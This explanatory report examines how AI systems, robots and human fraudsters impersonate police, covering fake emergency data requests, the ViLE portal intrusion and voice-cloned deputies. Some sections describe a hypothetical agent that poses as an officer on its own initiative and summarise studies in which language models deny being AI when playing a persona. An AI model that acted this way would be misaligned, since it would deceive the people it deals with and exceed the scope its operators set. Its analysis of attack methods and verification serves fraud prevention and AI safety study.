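# AI systems and robots that pose as people or as police

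## What it means for a machine to impersonate an officer

A machine impersonates a police officer when it presents itself as one. The machine may be a program that talks on the phone or writes emails, or it may be a robot. The disguise is attractive because people do things for officers that they would not do for a stranger, such as opening a door or handing over a customer's records.

The best-known machine to impersonate a police officer is the T-1000, a fictional shape-changer in James Cameron's film *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). Sent back from the future to kill a boy named John Connor, it ambushes a Los Angeles police officer, takes on his identity, and uses the computer in the patrol car to track the boy. William Wisher, who wrote the script with Cameron, said the disguise let the machine go places and do things without anyone questioning it.

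The T-1000 gets its identity as an officer by violence, and the police car then gives it access to the police computer. People today fear that a machine will do the reverse, first breaking into a police database and then using what it finds there to pose as an officer.

### The four steps

The feared case has four steps. The machine gets into a restricted database, such as police files, and takes an identity from it. It then presents that identity to someone, who does what the supposed officer asks.

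| Step | How it can fail | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the database | The login fails, or the account has no right to see the file | Login records, search logs, security alerts |
| Taking an identity | The files hold a name and badge number but nothing that would let an outsider act as the officer | Traces of copying, later offers to sell the data |
| Presenting the identity | The listener notices something odd, or rings the police station to check | Emails, call recordings, a witness's memory |
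| Being obeyed | The listener believes the claim and still refuses, because a rule demands a court order | Money sent, data handed over, a door opened |

Evidence of one step is weak evidence of the others. An impostor can copy a sergeant's name from a police force's public website without breaking in, and an intruder who reads ten thousand files and sells them may never speak to anyone. The traces also provide little evidence of who or what left them. A login record identifies an account, but it looks the same whether the account's owner, a thief or a program entered the password. A documented break-in and a documented fake call therefore do not establish that the feared machine exists unless someone can show that one machine did both.

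People also do not always obey an officer they believe is real. When a life is in danger, police can send a company an emergency data request, which asks for customer data without a court order. A clerk who believes the request has little reason to delay. But an employee who believes an officer still cannot open a time-locked vault until the lock releases.

*The Shadow of Fraud* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI-assisted deception, describes a more general sequence in which an attacker gathers information, builds a relationship with the target, exploits that relationship, and carries out the attack. A police database is only one source of information. Claiming to be an officer mostly shortens the relationship-building stage, since a supposed officer can immediately ask for trust that a stranger might need weeks to earn.

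### Impersonation, credentials and access

Impersonation means falsely claiming to be a particular person or to hold an office or status. A man impersonates an electrician if he puts on a fluorescent jacket and falsely tells festival staff that he is one of the electricians. Deception is a broader term for deliberately leading someone to believe something false. A seller who winds back a car's mileage counter deceives the buyer without pretending to be anyone else.

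Social engineering is getting access or information by deceiving people rather than by breaking a lock or hacking software. The standard example is a caller who claims to be from the IT department and asks an employee for her password. Yu and colleagues list several varieties, including pretexting, in which the attacker invents a situation that pressures the target to disclose something, and vishing, in which the attacker telephones and claims to represent a bank, a government agency or a support team. A fake police call usually combines pretexting and vishing.

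A credential is anything that proves an identity or a right of access, such as a hospital staff pass. Authentication is checking that someone is who they claim to be, as when a guard compares the photograph on the pass with the holder's face. Authorisation is deciding what an authenticated person or program may do, so a nurse's pass might open the ward but not the drug store. Police systems need both checks because an officer who logs in properly may still have no legitimate reason to look up her neighbour.

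Engineers use a narrower definition of authentication. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Glossary* defines it as a process in which a claimant proves "possession and control" of something tied to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. A system that checks passwords can therefore work as designed and still admit an impostor who has an officer's password.

### Why a secret fact proves little

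A caller who correctly gives an officer's full name, date of birth and badge number has not proved that they are that officer, though many listeners would think so. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set requirements for online identity checks, distinguish validation, which establishes that the facts are accurate and relate to a real person, from verification, which establishes that the applicant is that person. The caller has passed only validation, and the guidelines forbid using knowledge questions for verification.

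The reason is that facts can be copied. The trade outlet PYMNTS, reporting on the previous edition of the guidelines, quoted David Temoshok of NIST as saying that data breaches had made the answers to such questions "pretty much publicly available", and pointed to the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax. A police force also cannot replace a stolen date of birth the way it can reset a stolen password within minutes.

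A little arithmetic shows how fast a secret loses its value. The rule for updating odds is

odds after the answer = odds before × (chance that a real officer knows the fact ÷ chance that an impostor knows it).

If every real officer knows a particular fact and only one impostor in a hundred does, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the caller is genuine by 100. If the file containing that fact has leaked and every impostor has read it, a correct answer does not change the odds. The listener on the telephone cannot tell whether the file has leaked, so a police database is valuable to an impostor because it supplies the details that people say only the police could know.

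A wrong answer to a knowledge question is more informative than a right one, because few real officers get their own badge number wrong. That may be why NIST still permits such questions as one part of a fraud-control programme.

An identity check cannot establish that someone is a police officer. A woman who proves that she is Jane Smith, for example, may have left the force last year. Only the force can confirm that she is still an officer and that her request is police business.

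### Software, voices and bodies

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a telephone line. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions in text, an agent can act on the world, for example by looking up a company's telephone number, calling it and filling in the company's web form. It could in principle carry out all four steps of the feared case.

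A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. A deepfake is video, an image or sound that AI has made or altered to show a person doing or saying something they did not. Both can be used in the third step, but neither gives access to a database. Impersonating an office may require neither, because someone who has never heard the real sergeant will accept any plausible voice.

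Unlike software, a robot has a body, which is mostly a handicap for an impostor. Software can place a thousand calls at once from another country, and the people who answer cannot see it. A robot can be in only one place at a time, costs money to build, and can be seized by police. Present-day robots also cannot take on a person's appearance as the T-1000 does, and someone standing next to one can ordinarily tell what it is. A robot that claimed authority would have to rely on its markings, its manner or someone else's voice. People might defer to it even though they knew it was a machine, so this is a different problem from passing for human.

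### Three degrees of initiative

Reports of AI impersonation often leave open whose idea it was. There are three possibilities, and they call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, a person uses AI as a tool. A fraudster clones a police chief's voice, chooses a victim and places the call. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was an early statement of this worry. The report grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford, looked about five years ahead and listed speech synthesis for impersonation among the new attacks to expect. Its argument was largely about labour. Tailored deception used to take skilled human work, so attackers had to choose between deceiving many people badly and a few people well, and automation would ease that trade-off. The report also noted that much of robotics had changed far less over the preceding decade than other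 parts of the field. It covered only cases in which a person or organisation sets out to do harm, and left unintended behaviour by AI systems to a separate literature.

In the second case, an operator tells an AI agent to obtain a customer's address and to say it is calling from the police. The human decides on the lie, but the machine chooses the words and answers objections. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, shows how readily models of that period kept up such an act. The researchers told three commercial language models to maintain a human persona, then asked each of them five direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times apiece. No model said it was an AI in any of the 300 trials. The models only had to chat, so the result applies only to the third step.

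In the third case, the agent impersonates an officer without being asked to. The operator wants the address and doesn't say how to get it. The agent finds that the help desk deals only with police, so it introduces itself as an officer. This is an unsanctioned action, meaning one outside the scope an agent's operators set for it. An agent does not need hostile aims of its own to do this. Even the T-1000 is assigned its target, though it appears to work out the disguise for itself.

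The last two cases can be hard to tell apart. An operator who writes "do whatever it takes" has neither ordered a false identity nor ruled one out. Interpreting test incidents, including one in the UK in July 2026, therefore requires knowing the agent's exact instructions.

### Lies and mistakes

A language model can falsely claim to be human without lying. It learns from text that people wrote, and when it plays a role, it may just say what a person in that role would say.

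*RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, comes closest to isolating what models claim about themselves without instruction. The researchers gave models a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, without telling them whether to admit to being AI, then asked them direct questions that real people had written or spoken. The 17 text models clearly admitted to being AI at rates from 8% to 92%. When the researchers added one instruction to suppress disclosure, even the best performers fell below 30%. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found the same pattern. Models often admitted to being AI under a neutral prompt, did so much less when playing a named character, and almost never did so when told to deny it.

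*RealityTest* sorted replies into clear admissions, evasions and outright claims to be human, and counted only clear admissions as disclosure. A low disclosure rate may therefore reflect evasion rather than lying. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) also counts a passing reference to the model's neural network as disclosure, even when the reply otherwise stays in character, so percentages from the two studies are not comparable.

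*RealityTest* also found that, in text, the wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation in disclosure and the choice of model for 18%. Answers that change with the phrasing look more like inconsistency than deliberate deception, though this evidence is suggestive at best, and a false answer misleads the person either way. Better evidence of deliberate deception would be a false claim that gets the agent past an obstacle, together with working notes in which the agent correctly describes itself as a program.

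Gausen and colleagues want models always to answer truthfully when someone asks whether they are human. They treat questions about role differently, since a model may truthfully say that it is a maths tutor. "Are you a police officer?" would count as a question about role, but a program that can tutor does not have police powers unless the law confers them. A machine could therefore pass the disclosure test by disclosing that it is an AI, yet still impersonate the police by falsely claiming to call on their behalf.

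### The kinds of evidence

Court files and companies' accounts of break-ins give the most detail about how an impostor worked, but they cover only discovered schemes and seldom settle whether AI was involved. Crime statistics cover far more cases, but they count reports, and victims who say a voice was synthetic are usually guessing. Surveys have trouble finding the serious cases. *RealityTest* surveyed 503 people in the UK and found that 62.6% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, but most of their accounts concerned customer service. Fraud and impersonation came up so rarely that the researchers searched online forums for examples.

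Unlike human fraudsters, AI agents can leave a complete log of what they did. But the developer often controls that log, and a striking incident does not show how many other runs were uneventful.

Experiments can establish cause where records cannot, but their settings differ from everyday life. People who have agreed to judge recordings are more on guard than someone answering the telephone at work, and a robot experiment usually involves one machine in one building with a researcher close by. The results of tests of automatic detectors depend on which fakes the testers chose and on how common fakes are in the test set, which generally contains a far higher share of them than an ordinary telephone line. Studies of trust mostly record the attitudes people report, which may differ from what they do when an officer rings. Statutes set out what is forbidden and to whom, but not how often people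 break them or get caught.

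## How intruders have used police accounts and databases

People have broken into police accounts and posed as officers for years without AI. Court papers, official warnings and admissions by deceived companies show that they often got in with a stolen password. The impostors in these cases wanted an officer's email account because companies will send private data to a police address when a life seems to be at stake. They had little use for the files in police databases.

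### Emergency data requests

US police ordinarily need a warrant or a subpoena to find out who owns a social media account. Emergency data requests require neither, as KrebsOnSecurity (2022), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, explained on 29 March that year. Federal, state and local police can all send these requests, and companies also answer police abroad.

Companies typically have no legal duty to comply. According to Malwarebytes' *Hackers fool major tech companies into handing over data* (2022), a blog post by a security software firm, they do so as a sign of good faith. They also have a strong reason to be quick. A clerk who refuses a genuine request may cost someone their life, while a clerk who answers a fake one gives a customer's data to a criminal. Let p be the chance that the request is genuine, D the harm from refusing a genuine request and L the harm from answering a fake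 one. Answering is then the better choice whenever

p × D > (1 − p) × L.

Suppose the clerk counts refusing a genuine emergency request as 100 times worse than giving data to an impostor. Answering is then the better choice as long as more than 1 request in 101 is genuine, which is why impostors invent threats to life. But a leak can do serious harm. In BusinessWorld's 2022 report *Tech giants duped into giving up clients' personal data*, four federal law enforcement officials and two industry investigators said that criminals had used data from fake requests to harass and sexually extort minors. Three of these people, all anonymous, named Meta, Apple, Google, Snap, Twitter and Discord among the companies that had complied.

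Companies have trouble checking whether a demand really comes from the police. The United States has roughly 18,000 police jurisdictions, and the former federal prosecutor Mark Rasch told KrebsOnSecurity that there is no validated master list of people entitled to make the demand. Any such list would keep changing. Companies have therefore tended to check only that the email came from a real police domain, which is a weak test even if nearly every force guards its email well. An impostor needs just one hijacked account, and if one US force in a thousand had one on a given day, about 18 forces' accounts would be available.

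In early 2022, the chat platform Discord gave an impostor the internet address history of accounts tied to the phone number of an 18-year-old in Indiana. Discord told KrebsOnSecurity that it had confirmed the police account making the request was genuine, and learned only later that someone had taken it over. The impostor met NIST's definition of authentication by controlling an officer's mailbox, despite not being the officer.

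### The trade in police email accounts

In August 2024 the FBI noticed more posts on criminal forums about fake emergency requests, and on 4 November it warned companies in *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024). The bureau thought criminals were probably getting into US and foreign government email accounts and using them to ask US companies for customer data. One seller offered government addresses, real stolen subpoenas and guidance on making a request. Another claimed to own addresses from more than 25 countries, and someone else charged $100 for lessons.

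The people who posted these advertisements had good reason to exaggerate. The FBI reported the outcome of only one request. In March 2024 a forum member posted pictures of a false request to PayPal under a mutual legal assistance treaty, an agreement by which countries help with each other's criminal investigations. The request concerned a supposed child-trafficking inquiry and included a case number and a legal code, but PayPal refused it.

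Asking prices for police-style requests have risen. KrebsOnSecurity found an April 2021 advertisement, which it traced to a 14-year-old in the United Kingdom, offering them for $100 to $250 each. In a follow-up article, KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported that one seller wanted $1,000 to $3,000 and promised a refund if no data arrived. Because the later price applies only to successful requests, part of the rise may cover the seller's failed ones. The rise may also mean that companies have become harder to fool.

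Revolut, a British financial technology company, confirmed in September 2026 that it had given customer data to fraudsters who wrote from a real government agency's email address. Martin (2026) reported in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account* that images from the alleged attackers pointed to an Italian domain, though no Italian authority confirmed this. Revolut said the fraud affected a limited number of customers. Some of them shared notices that listed passport copies, bank statements and the selfies customers take to prove their identity, which the fraudsters could use to impersonate them.

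### The ViLE case

Two young Americans, Sagar Steven Singh and Nicholas Ceraolo, intruded into a police system, and the public record of their case is unusually full. They belonged to ViLE, a group that collected people's personal details and made victims pay to keep those details off a public website. Justin Getz, a special agent with Homeland Security Investigations, set out the evidence in a sworn statement, *Affidavit and Complaint in Support of an Application for an Arrest Warrant* (Getz, 2023).

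On 7 May 2022, Singh logged in to a federal law enforcement agency's web portal with a local police officer's username and password. The portal, which the agency used to share intelligence with state and local forces, gave access to records of drug and cash seizures. Singh opened several user guides and some databases on drug seizures. He also clicked on links to the agency's other databases but could not get in because they required separate credentials.

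Singh boasted about the login in an online chat while he was still connected. The next day he gave the password to Ceraolo, who replied that it worked and that they were all going to get raided one of these days. Ceraolo shared the password with others and discussed with one of them how to use automated tools to copy data from the portal in bulk.

By 9 May Singh was using his access to the portal to frighten a victim. He sent them their own social security number, driver's licence number and home address, threatened their parents and demanded the logins to their Instagram accounts. He said that the portal let him request information on anyone in the United States. Getz did not say that the victim's details came from the portal, and ViLE had other sources, including corrupt company insiders and customer service staff whom its members tricked. Singh may have found the portal more useful for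 frightening the victim than for finding data.

Getz did not name the agency. The Star's *Man hacks law enforcement database to extort victim and threaten family* (2024), citing the news outlet VICE, identified it as the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). That fits a report by KrebsOnSecurity (2022), published on 12 May 2022, of a tip about a stolen login to a DEA system that can search 16 federal databases. Officers could log in with a secure identity card, but the login page also seemed to accept a password. KrebsOnSecurity's source, who ran a website for publishing people's private details, claimed that the intruder had needed only a password. The DEA would not comment on whether the claims were true.

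Ceraolo had begun posing as an officer months before the portal login. According to Getz, Ceraolo had got into the email account of a Bangladeshi police official and used it to write to American companies. On 22 February 2022 he told a social media platform that one of its users had taken part in "child extortion" and had threatened Bangladeshi officials. The platform sent him the user's telephone number, email address and internet address the same day. Within about three hours the details were circulating among ViLE members.

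His other attempts failed. In March a company that runs an online game refused a similar request and publicly celebrated spotting the fraud. He also approached a facial recognition firm that sells only to law enforcement and government customers, asking for a discount for a "rather large team" of officers, and it turned him down. Angry at the game company, Ceraolo then had an associate pose as an American police officer and send a forged subpoena to one of its suppliers, from a web domain made to look like a local police department's. The supplier asked for more information and gave him nothing. These four attempts, one of which succeeded, can't be used to estimate a general success rate, because Getz included only what he needed to justify an arrest.

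Ceraolo pleaded guilty on 30 May 2024 and Singh on 17 June, both to conspiring to commit computer intrusion and aggravated identity theft (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Two Men Plead Guilty to Computer Intrusion and Aggravated Identity Theft*, 2024). The complaint had put the Bangladeshi emails under a different charge, wire fraud conspiracy, so the pleas are stronger evidence of the portal login than of the details of the police impersonation. Both men faced a minimum of two years in prison. A year later Ceraolo received 25 months and Singh 27 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Two Men Sentenced to Prison for Aggravated Identity Theft*, 2025).

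### Later thefts from police systems

The Florida motor vehicle department said that criminals also used a police login in September 2026 to enter DAVID, its restricted database of driver and vehicle records. According to Tampa Bay 28's *Plant City police employee credentials led to Florida DMV data breach* (2026), the agency said a user at the Plant City Police Department had improperly stored their login on a personal device.

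ShinyHunters, the hacking group that claimed the break-in, gave a different account. It said it had exploited a flaw in the password reset process and entered several accounts, according to Infobae's *Florida confirmó un hackeo en su base de datos de licencias* (2026). Florida did not confirm this flaw. If the group was right, better habits in Plant City would not have kept it out. Infobae's *Una contraseña guardada en un dispositivo personal detonó el masivo hackeo* (2026) reported that the exposed data included driving licences and images of documents. The state has not confirmed the group's figure of more than 200,000 drivers' records. Such files would help a thief pose as a Florida driver, but would be of little use for impersonating a Florida officer.

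Data about officers would be more useful to an impostor. In July 2026 thieves took the names, employers and work email addresses of police officers and staff from the Police National Legal Database, a legal reference service that the 43 forces of England and Wales use. The service found no evidence that passwords had leaked, according to ITPro's *Police National Legal Database confirms data leaked on the dark web* (2026). An impostor could use this list to give a real officer's name, but not to send email from that officer's account.

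Two larger claims remain unconfirmed. In September 2026, ShinyHunters said it had sensitive data on nearly all FBI agents, and the FBI was investigating the claim, according to *Hackers Claim Breach Exposed 'Very Sensitive Data' on Nearly All FBI Agents* (2026), an article on the police news site Officer.com. In November, the same site published *Reports: FBI Investigating Apparent Hack of National Crime Database* (Vince, 2026), which described an investigation into an apparent hack of the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's central database of crime records.

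Intruders can also use deception to get into police systems. In March 2026, a hacker claimed to have copied more than 8 million confidential police tips from P3 Global Intel, a company that handles them for law enforcement. The hacker said in an email that they had taken over a customer's account by social engineering and then exploited a software flaw. Reuters could not immediately verify the claims, though another outlet had confirmed some of the material with people who had sent in tips (*Hacker Says They Compromised Millions of Confidential Police Tips*, 2026).

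### False officers who needed no database

In November 2021 someone used a real FBI address to send thousands of emails warning of a nonexistent cyberattack. The sender had exploited a misconfiguration in the Law Enforcement Enterprise Portal, which the FBI uses to communicate with state and local police. The emails came from a server that the bureau used only for the portal's notifications, according to FedScoop's *FBI confirms Law Enforcement Enterprise Portal compromise in cyberattack* (2021). In a statement to KrebsOnSecurity (2021), the FBI said that nobody had accessed any data on its network.

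The hoaxer did not steal an officer's identity or read any files. But anyone who checked the sender's domain, as companies do with emergency requests, would have found that it belonged to the FBI. The portal had an authorisation flaw that let an outsider send messages only the bureau had a right to send.

Fraudsters in Australia used the authority of the police without gaining improper access to a police computer. ReportCyber, the national website for reporting cybercrime, lets people file a report on behalf of a victim. The fraudsters used illicitly obtained names, email addresses and phone numbers to file false reports about the people they planned to rob.

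The Australian Federal Police (AFP) described one attempt to steal cryptocurrency in *Scammers impersonate police to target victims for cryptocurrency/seed wallet theft* (2025). A caller who claimed to be from the AFP told the target that police had made an arrest and found the target's details in a data breach. He gave an official reference number and invited the target to look it up on ReportCyber, where the report appeared. A second caller, who claimed to be from the target's cryptocurrency platform, quoted the same number and asked the target to transfer money to a supposedly safer "cold storage" account. The target became suspicious and hung up.

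The reference number and the website were real, but the number showed only that somebody had filed a report. The fraudster had filed that report and so knew the number. The second caller also proved nothing by knowing the number, because he had got it from the first caller.

The Australian Federal Police's *Scam alert* (2026) warns that callers later claimed to work for Operation Firestorm, a genuine AFP operation against scams, and that some made video calls from a staged police office. American fraudsters have used a simpler method, sending targets to the DEA's web page for its intelligence centre, *El Paso Intelligence Center (EPIC)*, to back up a false identity. The page carries a warning about this scam, and it can confirm only that the centre exists.

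### Which checks failed

The table sets the main cases against the four steps of the feared case.

| Case | Entered a restricted database? | Identity used | Posed as police or government to a person? | Obeyed? | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLE, portal login | Yes | A US officer's password | No, only to the login page | Does not apply | The portal accepted a stolen password |
| ViLE, Bangladeshi account | No | A police official's mailbox | Yes | By one company of three | One platform trusted a police address |
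| Discord | No | A police mailbox | Yes | Yes | Discord verified the account but not its user |
| Revolut | No | A government mailbox | Yes | Yes | Revolut answered a hijacked government address |
| Florida | Yes | A police employee's login | No known case | Does not apply | Disputed: a stolen login or a faulty password reset |
| FBI emails | No | A genuine FBI address | Yes | Unknown | The portal let an outsider send mail |
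| ReportCyber | No | A claimed AFP officer | Yes | Not in the AFP's example | The website accepted a report the victim knew nothing about |

No intruder in these cases is known to have followed the feared sequence of taking an officer's identity from a database and then using it to deceive someone. Each step has occurred somewhere, but not in that order. The intruders who got into a database already had an officer's credential or a way to get in without one.

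### Protecting the accounts

Many of these cases began with a stolen login. The obvious remedy is multi-factor login, which requires something besides the password, such as a card or a code from a device. The FBI recommends a form that resists phishing, meaning that a user cannot be tricked into giving the proof away, along with passwords of at least 16 characters. A strong login does not help if an intruder can use a weaker one instead. If KrebsOnSecurity's source was right, the DEA portal offered a card login but also accepted a password alone, so the card login would not have stopped an intruder who had a password.

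Limiting what each account can reach also restricts intruders who get in. Singh used a stolen password to enter the portal and some drug-seizure databases, but he could not enter the agency's other databases because they required a separate login. The FBI advises giving accounts only the privileges they need and turning on administrator privileges only for as long as a task takes.

Logs mostly help to identify intruders after the event. Getz matched the agency's server records with Singh's computer, and matched the internet address used for the portal login with one used earlier to open a social media account in Singh's name. These matches are strong evidence of who used the officer's password, but they came too late for the victim whom Singh had threatened. To stop an intruder in time, someone has to notice unusual activity on an account, such as a local officer suddenly reading every user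 guide on a federal portal.

### Verifying the request

Companies can also examine incoming requests more closely. The FBI suggests checking for doctored signatures and logos, and for legal language from the wrong country. For example, a police force outside the United States would not attach an American subpoena. These checks catch careless forgers, but the real stolen subpoenas offered by the forum seller could get past them.

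The bureau also advises companies in doubt to contact the sender and the authority that supposedly made the request. Replying to the email does not help if an impostor controls the mailbox. Android Authority reported in 2022 that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had proposed a confirmation call. Scamwatch, the Australian government's scam warning service, similarly advises the public to find the organisation's number themselves and ring back. Such a call would probably have exposed the false Bangladeshi officer. But calling takes time, and a company that receives a request from a small force at three in the morning may not reach anyone who can confirm it.

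Stamos also wanted police to send requests through dedicated portals, where companies can more easily spot hijacked accounts. Kodex, founded by the former FBI agent Matt Donahue, runs one for 60 technology companies. Officials must register before they can ask for data, and Kodex rates them on their record of valid requests. Kodex told KrebsOnSecurity in 2024 that it had processed 1,597 emergency requests in a year and that 485 of them, about 30 per cent, had failed a second round of verification.

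The 30 per cent figure does not measure how many emergency requests are fake, because a real officer with poor paperwork can fail verification and a good forger with a hijacked account can pass. It also covers only the companies that use Kodex. Verizon alone received more than 36,000 emergency requests in the second half of 2023, about 200 a day. Some criminals now advertise hacked or fraudulently created Kodex accounts. Donahue described how an impostor might build trust by first asking a company to freeze an account, which reveals no data, and then returning weeks later to seize the money.

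In 2021 US senators introduced the Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act, which would have required courts to sign certain orders digitally, including those authorising surveillance. Digital signatures would make forged court orders easier to spot, but not fake emergency requests, because emergency requests don't include a court order. Route Fifty's *Compromised Email Behind Fake Emergency Data Requests* (2022) nonetheless presented the bill as an answer to them.

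Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at Berkeley, thought the only real fix was for the FBI to vouch for the identity of every state and local officer. He doubted that even this would work, because the FBI would still have to judge in real time whether a small department had really sent a request. *Criminals Exploiting FBI Emergency Data Requests* (2024), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, compares the procedure to a backdoor in encryption, which criminals will use once it exists for the police. The comparison is partly fair, but abolishing emergency requests would also delay help for people in real danger. It seems better for the company to call the department back on a number it already has, since this takes minutes and keeps emergency requests available.

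Australia's ReportCyber began sending a one-time password to the email address given in a report, to stop people from validating reports in someone else's name. According to Scamwatch, fraudsters now phone the target and ask for the password.

### The intruders nobody caught

In most recorded cases, the intruders drew attention to themselves. Singh boasted to friends and threatened a victim in writing. ShinyHunters advertised the Florida break-in on the dark web, and an account claiming responsibility for the Revolut fraud posted customers' data on Telegram. In the DEA case, KrebsOnSecurity received a tip on 8 May 2022, a day after Singh's login, and passed the details to the authorities. Agents searched Ceraolo's home on 11 May. Getz did not say what led the agents there, so the case is poor evidence that the portal's monitoring would have caught the intruders.

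An intruder might look up one address, tell nobody and log out, leaving a record that looks like an officer's ordinary search. Fake data requests can also go unnoticed, because a company that never learns it was deceived will count them as genuine, and even Discord found out only afterwards. Ten known cases could come from a total of 20 or 1,000, and nobody can tell which from the court files.

The gap also distorts the picture of who the intruders are. Prosecutors' files over-represent young, talkative offenders within reach of an American court. They would probably not include a foreign intelligence service that had read police files for years, or a careful person using an AI agent. In 2022 KrebsOnSecurity asked the FBI whether anyone had used the bureau's systems to send fake emergency requests, and the FBI declined to answer. Florida has not said whether anyone used the Plant City login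 before the intrusion it discovered on 4 September 2026.

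## Crime reports of AI used to imitate police and officials

The break-ins and false data requests described above did not depend on AI. But since 2023, fraudsters have also used AI to imitate officials, often by faking a voice, and the FBI has begun to count complaints that mention AI. In the recorded cases, people appear to have planned the fraud and used AI as a tool. None shows signs of an AI agent deciding by itself to pose as an officer.

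### Messages in the names of senior officials

In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals posing as senior US officials were sending texts and AI-generated voice messages. The senders wanted to get into people's accounts, according to *FBI Warns of AI Voice Impersonation Scams Targeting U.S. Officials* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

A further FBI alert on 19 December described a longer campaign, going back to 2023 according to a summary on the blog Data Privacy + Security Insider. The impostors posed as members of Congress and as state, White House and Cabinet-level officials, and their targets included the officials' relatives and acquaintances.

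An impostor would send a text message, then ask the target to move to an encrypted app such as Signal. There the impostor might discuss current events, propose a meeting with a high-ranking official or tell the target of an appointment to a company's board. Later requests included copies of personal documents, a wire transfer abroad and an introduction to someone the target knew. Some impostors asked for an authentication code that would let them sync their own device with the target's contact list. They could then use the stolen contacts to find new targets. These impostors got data by deceiving people, whereas in the feared case the impostor has the data before deceiving anyone.

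Simple News Channel's *Scammers are raking in millions by impersonating US government officials* (2026) lists Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, among those criminals have imitated. According to Nickel's *Scammers are raking in millions by impersonating U.S. government officials*, those who posed as Rubio were trying to uncover government secrets, but this is not evidence that anyone told them any. A voice clone is more useful for imitating Wiles than in an ordinary police scam, because her acquaintances know how she sounds.

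Press coverage can make the campaign look like many separate events. The OECD entry lists dozens of articles about the single warning of May 2025, each with a label and a machine-written explanation of it. Nearly all are labelled "incident", meaning that AI had already led to harm, but one from the broadcaster KSTU is labelled "hazard" because it described no harm that had yet happened. Counting these labels would therefore measure how news outlets worded the story.

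### False FBI videos and complaint forms

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. In July 2026 the FBI warned that fraudsters were using AI-generated videos of one of its senior leaders to send people to a copy of the IC3 website. Only the copy's complaint form worked, and every other link led back to the home page. The form asked for a name, telephone number, email address, type of scam and estimated loss. Anyone who submitted it received a reference number and a promise that someone would be in touch.

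The answers would give fraudsters a list of people who had already lost money and how much they had lost. Almost everyone who complained to the FBI about this scheme said that someone had claimed to have recovered their money or offered to help recover it.

Another version uses no video. A victim who begins to recognize a fraud tells the fraudsters that they will report it to the FBI. A false FBI agent then contacts the victim on Facebook Messenger and sends a link for updating the report. The agent seems well informed because the victim told the fraudsters about the complaint, much as the false Australian officers knew the number of a report they had filed themselves.

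The copied website may also lower the official count of frauds, because someone who fills in the fake form will probably believe they have reported the fraud to the FBI and may never file a real complaint.

### Cloned deputies and a forged police card

In October 2026 the sheriff of Osceola County, Florida, warned that callers were cloning the voices of his staff. At least 40 residents had received calls from someone claiming to be a deputy in recent months, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *AI scammers clone deputies' voices to demand money from Osceola County residents*. The callers typically said the resident had missed jury duty or had an outstanding arrest warrant, then demanded money, sometimes in cryptocurrency. The sheriff's office did not know of anyone who had paid.

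Gazeta News' *Golpe com inteligência artificial clona voz de capitão da polícia na Flórida* (2026) reports about 40 scams involving false warrants or missed jury service in the county in 2026. The number that used cloned voices may be much smaller, since fraudsters can make such calls in their own voices. In the best-described example, a voicemail caller identifies himself as Captain Steve Moser, a real officer. The message came with Moser's photograph from the sheriff's office website. Sheriff Chris Blackmon said that it was Moser's voice but that "the entire thing's AI".

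Moser knows whether he made the call, so his word is enough to establish the impersonation. A technical examination of the recording would be better evidence of how it was done than the sheriff's judgment by ear. Voice cloning is plausible. Perry Carpenter, a cybersecurity specialist, demonstrated the technique to a local television station and said that some tools need only five seconds of recorded speech, while others need about 20. A recording of one public speech by an officer would be long enough. The fraudsters could therefore have got the name, the face and the voice without entering a restricted database. A voicemail is also easier to fake than a live call, because the listener cannot ask questions.

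The amount stolen does not reliably show whether a caller used AI. Nobody in Osceola is known to have paid the supposed deputies. Herbet (2026), in *Florida woman loses $34K in bogus law enforcement phone scam, officials say*, reported that a Florida woman lost $34,000 to callers posing as law enforcement, and described the fraud as a phone scam that had resurfaced.

In a June 2026 case, a man on the South Korean island of Jeju used AI to forge a police identity card. He told a woman he had come to carry out a search and stole valuables worth 3 million won from her home, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Police ID Used in Robbery of Single Woman in Jeju*, a machine-written summary. Police arrested him and sent the case to prosecutors.

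AI made only the card, and the man still had to appear at the door, act like an officer and carry away the goods. A forger with ordinary image-editing software could have made a similar card, and few householders know what a real one looks like. AI may have made the card quicker or easier to produce, but the robbery is weak evidence that it let him do something earlier impostors could not.

### How many complaints mention AI

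The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 32,424 complaints of government impersonation in 2025, up from 17,367 in 2024 and 14,190 in 2023. Reported losses rose from $405.6 million in 2024 to $797.9 million in 2025, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. The average loss per complaint rose only slightly, from about $23,400 to $24,600, so most of the increase in losses came from the larger number of complaints. People who gave their age as 60 or over filed 27% of the complaints in 2025 and reported 52% of the losses.

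Only 260 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of about $7.06 million. The shares are

complaints: 260 ÷ 32,424 ≈ 0.8%

losses: $7.06 million ÷ $797.9 million ≈ 0.9%.

People mentioned AI in 2.2% of all IC3 complaints and 6.0% of investment fraud complaints. Nobody can yet say whether the figure for government impersonation is rising. The FBI published losses to AI-related scams for the first time in its 2025 report, according to FOX 5 New York's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

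The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI at all, so the count includes complaints from victims who wrongly guess that a voice was synthetic and leaves out those from victims who don't notice a voice clone. The FBI defines government impersonation as posing as a government official to collect or extort money. This covers posing as a tax inspector or a police officer, but it would not cover posing as Rubio to learn secrets.

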